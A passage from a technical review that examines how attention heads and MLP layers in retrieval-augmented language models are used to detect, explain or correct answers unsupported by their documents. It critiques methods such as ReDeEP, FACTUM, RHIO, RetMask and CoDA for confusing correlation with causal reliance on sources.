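| MIRAGE (Qi and colleagues) | People's judgments of whether a document supports the answer | 79 to 87% agreement, depending on the settings |
| MIRAGE (Qi and colleagues) | A language model's judgments of support, for long answers | Best F1 scores of 0.46 and 0.28 in two models, against 0.31 and 0.26 for their own citations |
| Copying-head probe (Kahardipraja and colleagues) | Whether the answer came from a document that contradicts memory, and where it occurs there | ROC AUC of 0.94 to 0.98; right position in 84 to 97% of cases |
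| One head's attention (*Reading Citations from Attention*) | GPT-4o's judgments of support | F1 scores of 0.83 to 0.86 |

Only the probe's validation tests where an answer came from. The other three comparisons use labels of whether a source supports the answer, although the methods are meant to show what the model used. If a model answers from memory while a supporting document is in the prompt, a perfect detector of source faithfulness should disagree with the label. A method that agrees closely with these labels is useful for finding evidence, but the agreement doesn't establish that the evidence influenced the answer.

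An example from Qi and colleagues shows how easily a document's support for a sentence gets confused with the model's reliance on that document. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but in the document it cited, the code stops the siren after a false alarm. MIRAGE cited nothing for the sentence, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document doesn't support it. But the model may have relied on the document and misread it. Deleting the document and checking whether the sentence changes would test this.

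The evidence for the single-head method is even weaker. *Reading Citations from Attention* claims to recover faithful citations, but its main experiments never change the head's output or remove the passages it selects. The head was also chosen because it attends to supporting sentences, so its high score for support is partly expected. The paper's limitations section discusses an unrelated method for merging fine-tuned models, which is another reason to treat the results with caution.

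### A test for a single answer

Suppose that a model, given five documents about employment, writes "German law guarantees at least 20 days of paid leave" and cites document 2. That document contains the sentence "German law guarantees employees on a five-day week at least 20 days of paid leave." The model may well have learned this fact in training. A test could go as follows:

1. Read document 2 by itself. It supports the figure only for a five-day week, so the answer has lost a qualification. Check the truth of the answer separately, against the law.
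2. Decide what to measure. Turn off random sampling, and record both the written answer and, if the model makes it available, the logit of "20" minus that of a plausible alternative such as "25".
3. Run the question without document 2, and then without any documents. If the answer is "20" both times, the model can supply it from memory.
4. Change the figure in document 2 to several other plausible values, one at a time. As a control, change an unrelated number in the same document.
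5. Keep the figure but change its context, for instance by making the sentence about sick leave. If the model still answers "20", either the number alone was enough or the answer had another source.
6. If other documents also contain the figure, change it there too, first separately and then together with document 2.
7. If the answer survives all this and the model's weights are available, intervene on its heads. Weaken the heads that recall facts, with and without the change to document 2, and do the same to matched random heads. Then change document 2 while holding the recalling heads at their original outputs.
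8. Test the citation separately. Keep the answer fixed, replace document 2 with one that mentions 20 days in another connection, and check whether the model still cites it.

If the answer changes to match each new figure in step 4 and the control has no effect, the answer depends on document 2, at least when the document differs from the model's memory. If the answer never follows the document and the margin doesn't change, the test provides no evidence of faithfulness to the source, although compensation could still hide a contribution. If the answer stays at "20" but the margin falls when document 2 changes, the document contributed to an answer that the model would have given anyway.

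Steps 1, 3 to 6 and 8 require only editing the prompt and running the model again. Companies often don't release their models' weights, and some don't provide logits either. For those models, a tester can show that an answer follows its source, but usually can't determine whether a document contributed to an answer that the model already knew.

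## Using head activity to detect or correct unfaithful answers

Checking a single answer by editing its source documents takes many runs of the model, too many for a service that answers thousands of questions a day. Several research groups have looked for a method that needs less computation, using the activity of heads and MLP layers. Some use this activity to predict which statements the documents don't support. Others change the activity or retrain the model to make such statements rarer.

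Predicting, controlling and explaining errors require different evidence. A signal that only correlates with errors can still predict them. Controlling errors requires a change to the model that makes them less frequent, and explaining an error requires finding what went wrong in the run that produced it. Papers on detection and correction often present their results as explanations too.

### How ReDeEP scores an answer

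Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built *ReDeEP*, a detector for hallucinations, meaning statements that contradict the retrieved documents or go beyond them. They hypothesize that a hallucinating model uses the documents too little and its memory too much, so they measure its use of each separately.

The external context score covers the documents. For one head, at one token of the answer:

1. Take the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most.
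2. Average the model's final-layer vectors for those tokens.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between this average and the final-layer vector at the answer token.

The parametric knowledge score covers memory. It converts the residual stream into next-token probabilities just before and just after an MLP layer, and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ. A large difference is supposed to mean that the layer added a lot from memory. Sun and colleagues average both scores over the answer and combine them:

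hallucination score = sum of parametric knowledge scores − β × sum of external context scores

The first sum runs over selected MLP layers and the second over selected copying heads. The weight β and the numbers of layers and heads come from validation data.

They looked for the components that matter using Llama-2-7B-chat and RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked hallucinations in answers, news summaries and descriptions of structured data. The later MLP layers had higher parametric knowledge scores when the model hallucinated. Of the 1,024 heads, 1,006 had higher external context scores for truthful responses, and the heads with the largest differences tended to be copying heads (correlation 0.41).

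Nearly every head shows the difference, which suggests a simpler explanation: the external context score partly measures how closely the answer resembles the document. All the heads' scores use the same final-layer vectors, so an answer that departs from the documents will probably score low whichever head one picks. The faster version of the detector relies even more on resemblance, because it uses a separate model to measure how similar in meaning whole passages of the answer are to the passages a head attends to.

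The selected components also vary too much to form one mechanism. The detector uses 1 to 11 heads and 1 to 30 MLP layers, depending on the model, dataset and version. Sun and colleagues describe the layers that inject memory as late ones, but the selection of 30 is from Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers.

The detector did work on the paper's data, as measured by AUC, which is how well the score separates hallucinated from truthful responses (guessing gives 0.5). With Llama-2-7B, the better version reached 0.75 on RAGTruth, slightly ahead of 0.73 for RAGAS, which asks another language model to check each claim. On Dolly (AC), a second set of summaries and questions with accurate documents, it reached 0.79, and the best competitor reached 0.71. The memory score sometimes added little. In the token-by-token version on RAGTruth, adding it to the external context score raised AUC from 0.723 to 0.733.

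### What the intervention tested

Sun and colleagues also replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random numbers and, separately, multiplied the output of five MLP layers by ten. As controls, they did the same to the nearest other heads in the same layers and to the nearest other MLP layers. Disturbing the selected components raised the model's loss much more than disturbing the controls. They conclude that the selected components are causally related to hallucination.

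The controls are well matched, but the researchers measured the loss only on truthful responses. The experiment shows that the model needs the copying heads to predict supported text, and that a tenfold increase in certain MLP outputs disrupts this prediction. It doesn't show that weak copying or strong recall caused the hallucinations in the dataset. Showing that would require changing those components in the runs that produced hallucinations.

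Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4o to assess whether the model had attended to the relevant part of the document in responses that contained hallucinations. GPT-4o judged that it had in 77.5% of cases. They infer that the model usually attends to the right passage but loses the information later. They suggest that heads like 10.7, which suppress copying, may be responsible, but they didn't test this. They also give no matching figure for truthful responses, so it is hard to say whether 77.5% is low or normal.

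Sun and colleagues then looked at truthful responses that the model could also produce without any documents. These had higher external context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than the hallucinated responses, which they take as support for their account. But the model could have answered these from memory, and the scores still suggest that it used the documents. A comparison with truthful answers that the model did not know beforehand would show whether the scores can distinguish use of the documents from use of memory.

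### New models, new domains and a simple baseline

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated the same two scores in Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about companies' financial reports. Later MLP layers again had higher memory scores for hallucinated text. They did not find the link with copying heads again, so they used the scores of all heads and layers, 476 in total, and used a classifier to identify the informative ones.

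This classifier reached an F1 score of 0.75 on whole responses. When prompted to judge the same responses, GPT-5 reached 0.84 and Qwen3-0.6B only 0.32. The small model's activity is therefore much more useful for detecting hallucinations than its judgments when prompted. The classifier caught 90% of the hallucinated responses, but 36% of the responses it flagged contained no hallucination.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, moved to a harder task, in which two Llama models wrote long reports from up to 15 documents and cited one document for each statement. The researchers measured activity at the digit of each citation and predicted whether the cited document supported the statement. They used four scores:

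- similarity between the citation token and the document tokens a head attends to, a refined form of the external context score;
- attention to the first token of the prompt;
- the length of the vector that an MLP layer writes;
- the cosine similarity between what the attention heads of a layer write and what its MLP layer writes.

They also calculated perplexity and ReDeEP's scores. Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were under its own predicted probabilities, and calculating it doesn't require analyzing heads.

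| AUC | ReDeEP's scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, RAGTruth (Sun and colleagues) | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B, RAGTruth (Sun and colleagues) | 0.73 to 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3-8B, Dolly (AC) (Sun and colleagues) | 0.67 to 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, citations (Dassen and colleagues) | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, citations (Dassen and colleagues) | 0.54 to 0.61 | 0.67 |

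On citations in the 8-billion-parameter model, ReDeEP's scores did worse than perplexity with all three classifiers that Dassen and colleagues tried. They re-implemented the scores and applied them to single digits, whereas Sun and colleagues averaged over responses, so this result doesn't test the original detector as a whole. It does show that the scores can lose their advantage on a new task. Perplexity may also have been a somewhat unreliable baseline in the original paper, because its results and those of three other baselines are identical to the last digit for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, which looks like a copying error.

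FACTUM's own four scores reached 0.74 in the larger model. Dassen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 37.5%, but this is relative to the lowest result from ReDeEP's scores, 0.54. The improvement over perplexity is about 10%.

### Does more MLP activity mean more hallucination?

FACTUM differs from ReDeEP on the role of memory. In both models, the MLP layers wrote longer vectors at correct citations than at wrong ones. Dassen and colleagues conclude that memory isn't simply a source of hallucination, and suggest that the model uses it to confirm what the document contains.

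The two results are less opposed than they appear, because they measure different things. Sun and colleagues measured how much an MLP layer changes the predicted words of an answer, while Dassen and colleagues measured the length of the vector it outputs at a citation digit. A long vector may hardly change the prediction. The digit is also an odd place to look for recalled facts, because the documents are numbered only in the prompt, so the model can't have learned the numbering in training. MLP layers do more than recall facts, and they may help choose the right number. Dassen and colleagues made no interventions, so their idea that the model checks its sources against memory remains a hypothesis.

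Dassen and colleagues also argue that the strategy changes with model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the outputs of heads and MLP layers agreed more closely when citations were correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they agreed less, which the paper interprets as specialisation. The 8-billion-parameter result holds for one of the three classifiers and reverses for the other two. The analysis of that model also used only the most predictive quarter of its components, while the analysis of the smaller model used all of them. Two models and 873 citations are too few to support a claim about how larger models differ.

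### A correct prediction with the wrong cause

All these detectors are trained on labels for whether a source supports a text. People supplied the original labels for RAGTruth. Tan and colleagues combined an existing detector with language-model judges, and Dassen and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which agreed substantially with human assessors on a sample of 100. In each case the judge compared a text with its source, so the labels don't measure source faithfulness, which is whether the answer causally depended on the source.

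Tan and colleagues' second experiment illustrates the difference. They asked GPT-4.1 mini the questions, fed its responses to Qwen3-0.6B, and used Qwen's activity to predict which responses were hallucinated. The F1 score was again 0.75, close to GPT-5's 0.77 on the same responses.

Suppose a company's report gives revenue of $412 million for 2024 and $388 million for 2023. Asked about 2024, GPT-4.1 mini takes the figure from the wrong column and answers "$388 million". When Qwen processes the report and the answer, its external context score is low and its memory score is high, so the detector flags the answer. The flag is correct, because the report doesn't support that figure for 2024. But ReDeEP's explanation, that memory outweighed the document, would be wrong here, because the number came from the document. Qwen's activity can't show how another model arrived at its answer.

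Now suppose that GPT-4.1 mini answers "$412 million" from memory because the report was in its training data. The answer matches the report, so the detector doesn't flag it, which is correct according to the label. The detector has classified both answers correctly, but anyone who used its scores to infer where the answers came from would be wrong both times.

The same can happen when the input is a model's own activity, because the detector is trained only to match the labels. To detect whether an answer relies on the document, it would need labels from experiments, such as changing the relevant figure in the document and checking whether the answer changes to match. The copying-head probe of Kahardipraja and colleagues comes closer to this, since its training documents contradict the model's memorized information.

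### Training against a model with masked heads

Masking retrieval heads makes a model's answers worse, as earlier experiments showed. Two methods use these worse answers as training material.

The first is RHIO, from Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*. In a pilot study with Llama-2 models, they masked up to 100 retrieval heads and found that long answers became less faithful to the documents, while masking other heads at random had no significant effect. The masked models made much the same kinds of mistakes as the models normally make, though this doesn't show that the mistakes have the same cause.

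They then trained a model on good answers and on answers from its masked version, with a marker in front of each to tell it which kind to write. When the trained model answers a question, they run it with both markers and combine the logits:

final logit = 1.2 × logit with the "faithful" marker − 0.2 × logit with the "unfaithful" marker

If a word has a logit of 5 with the first marker and 8 with the second, its final logit is 4.4, so it becomes less likely relative to words whose logits rise less in the unfaithful version.

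On five sets of questions that need long answers, an automatic checker measured how many of the statements in the answers were supported by the documents. Llama-2-7B's average score rose from 73.0 with ordinary fine-tuning to 82.4 with RHIO, about the same as GPT-4o's 82.3. But on one dataset, its answers covered fewer of the expected claims with RHIO, 42.1% compared with 47.9%, while GPT-4o covered 59.0%. RHIO also needs two runs of the model to generate each word. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning shows that RHIO as a whole helps, but not that the bad examples had to be produced by masking retrieval heads.

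Ma and Okazaki (2026) provide that control in *From Interpretability to Performance*. Their method, RetMask, trains a model to prefer its normal answers to those it gives with retrieval heads masked. They repeated the training with worse answers from other sources in place of the masked-head answers. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, with inputs of 128,000 tokens.

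| Source of the worse answers | Average of seven tasks | Questions on retrieved documents | Writing with citations | Re-ranking passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 46.40 | 58.58 | 3.09 | 13.73 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 48.68 | 59.71 | 5.25 | 18.16 |
| Other heads masked | 47.19 | 59.00 | 3.45 | 11.38 |
| Random heads masked | 47.04 | 59.29 | 3.88 | 10.79 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 60.83 | 4.22 | 13.44 |

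About half of the average 2.28-point gain also appears when the worse answers come from a smaller model. On questions about retrieved documents, the task most relevant to faithfulness, the smaller model was the better source of those answers. Retrieval heads matter most for re-ranking, where all the controls lowered the score. Ma and Okazaki highlight a 70% improvement in writing with citations, but the score rose only from 3.09 to 5.25, so the model is still very poor at it. Training on a second set of conversations gave a similar pattern.

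The gains were smaller in Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, RetMask raised its average from 44.73 to 45.62, while masking random heads raised it slightly more, to 45.86. Ma and Okazaki attribute the smaller gains to Qwen's less concentrated retrieval scores, which let the remaining heads make up for the masked ones, so the "worse" answers aren't much worse. The results from the four models they tested fit this explanation. The models mostly kept their general abilities, with small losses such as Llama's drop from 0.71 to 0.68 on a programming test.

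### Changing activity while the model answers

Other corrections need no training. Sun and colleagues check their detector's score at each token. When it passes a threshold, they multiply the copying heads' output by 2 or 5 and the selected MLP layers' output by 0.5 or 0.2. They used GPT-4o to compare the resulting answers with the unmodified model's, and concluded that the method reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent". They did not report applying the same multipliers to other, matched heads and layers, so the comparison doesn't show that the improvement depends on these particular components.

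CoDA, from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CoDA*, extends copying to heads that don't normally do it. It works in a few layers where ReDeEP's two scores best separate hallucinated from factual text. There it picks the document tokens that receive the most attention, as anchors. In every head, it then measures how similar each token's value vector is to the anchors' value vectors, rescales the similarity S to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the attention to that token by

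w = α + (2 − 2α) × σ(τ(S − 0.5))

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when S is 0.5. τ sets its steepness. A token with a similarity of 0.5 therefore keeps its normal attention weight. With α at 0.5, the most similar tokens can get up to 1.5 times their normal attention, and the least similar can get as little as half.

This strengthens whatever resembles the text the model already attends to, and that text may not be the right evidence. In the lease example, if the model attends to the landlord's clause, this would strengthen that clause's influence on the answer.

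Shi and colleagues measured context recall, which is meant to capture how closely answers follow the retrieved text, on six sets of questions. CoDA raised it from 60.3 to 73.1 on one set and from 61.8 to 63.1 on another. In their results, another method scored slightly higher than CoDA on two sets, although they write that CoDA was best on all six. Answers took 15 to 17% longer to generate with CoDA. GPT-4o rated CoDA better than Sun and colleagues' correction in 56 to 61% of RAGTruth examples. All the models were from the Llama family, and the main experiments compare CoDA with rival methods but not with random changes to attention of the same size.

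*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProbeRAG, which removes irrelevant text from the documents, uses a probe to detect whether the rest conflicts with the model's memory, and adjusts attention heads in response. Gao and colleagues report substantial gains in accuracy and faithfulness. They also found that a linear boundary separates the model's internal states when there is a conflict from its states when there is none. This shows only that the conflict can be decoded from those states. Removing irrelevant text could also help by itself, so crediting the heads with the gains would require comparing the full method with that step alone.

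Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits. They rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features chosen from many thousands, so an experimenter can strengthen or weaken one feature and leave the rest unchanged. In 2024, Yu Zhao and colleagues used such features in a method called SpARE to make models follow either the document or their memory when the two disagree. They reported results about 10% better than other ways of editing activations and 15% better than methods that, like RHIO's last step, contrast two sets of predictions. SpARE edits the residual stream, so it doesn't identify the heads responsible. It also steers the model's choice only when document and memory conflict, which leaves open what the model does when they agree.

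### What a successful correction proves

A successful correction shows that changing certain parts of a model can change its behaviour. If the correction also beats matched controls, changing those parts works better than changing others. Neither result shows that the same parts caused the original error.

Correcting an answer by changing one component doesn't show that the component caused the error. Suppose copying heads add 4 to the right answer's margin over a rival answer, a head that suppresses copying subtracts 3, and the model's memory of the rival subtracts 2. The margin is −1, so the model gives the rival answer. Doubling the copying heads' output raises the margin to 3 and corrects the mistake, if the other contributions stay the same. But the copying heads were working normally. The fault could lie in the suppression, as Sun and colleagues suspect, or in the memory, and removing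 either would also have corrected the answer. A better test would take pairs of similar questions, one answered correctly and one not, find which component's activity differs, and check whether swapping that activity between the questions moves the error from one to the other.

A better average score also does not show that each corrected answer depends on its source. The model may have switched to an answer it had also learned in training, or dropped a doubtful statement. Checking a particular answer still requires changing the document and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

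### Usefulness without a mechanism

Someone who wants fewer bad answers can reasonably reply that none of this matters much. Even without a correct theory of why they work, a detector that sends doubtful answers to a human checker only has to be accurate, and a training method only has to improve the model.

In FACTUM's evaluation, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote 572 citations, 107 of them wrong. At the precision and recall that Dassen and colleagues report, the detector would flag about 220 citations and catch about 74 of the wrong ones. Someone who checked 220 citations at random would expect to find 41 wrong ones. With perplexity, they would have to check about 284 to find 67. The detector saves work, although two of every three flags are false alarms and it misses about 33 wrong citations.

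This reply is sound as long as the tool is used in conditions close to those it was tested in. A well-supported mechanism would give some reason to expect the tool to work elsewhere. Without one, only new tests can show whether it does. ReDeEP, for example, scored well above perplexity on one task and below it on another. Users therefore need to retest a detector whenever their model or documents change, and compare it with a baseline that takes little compute.
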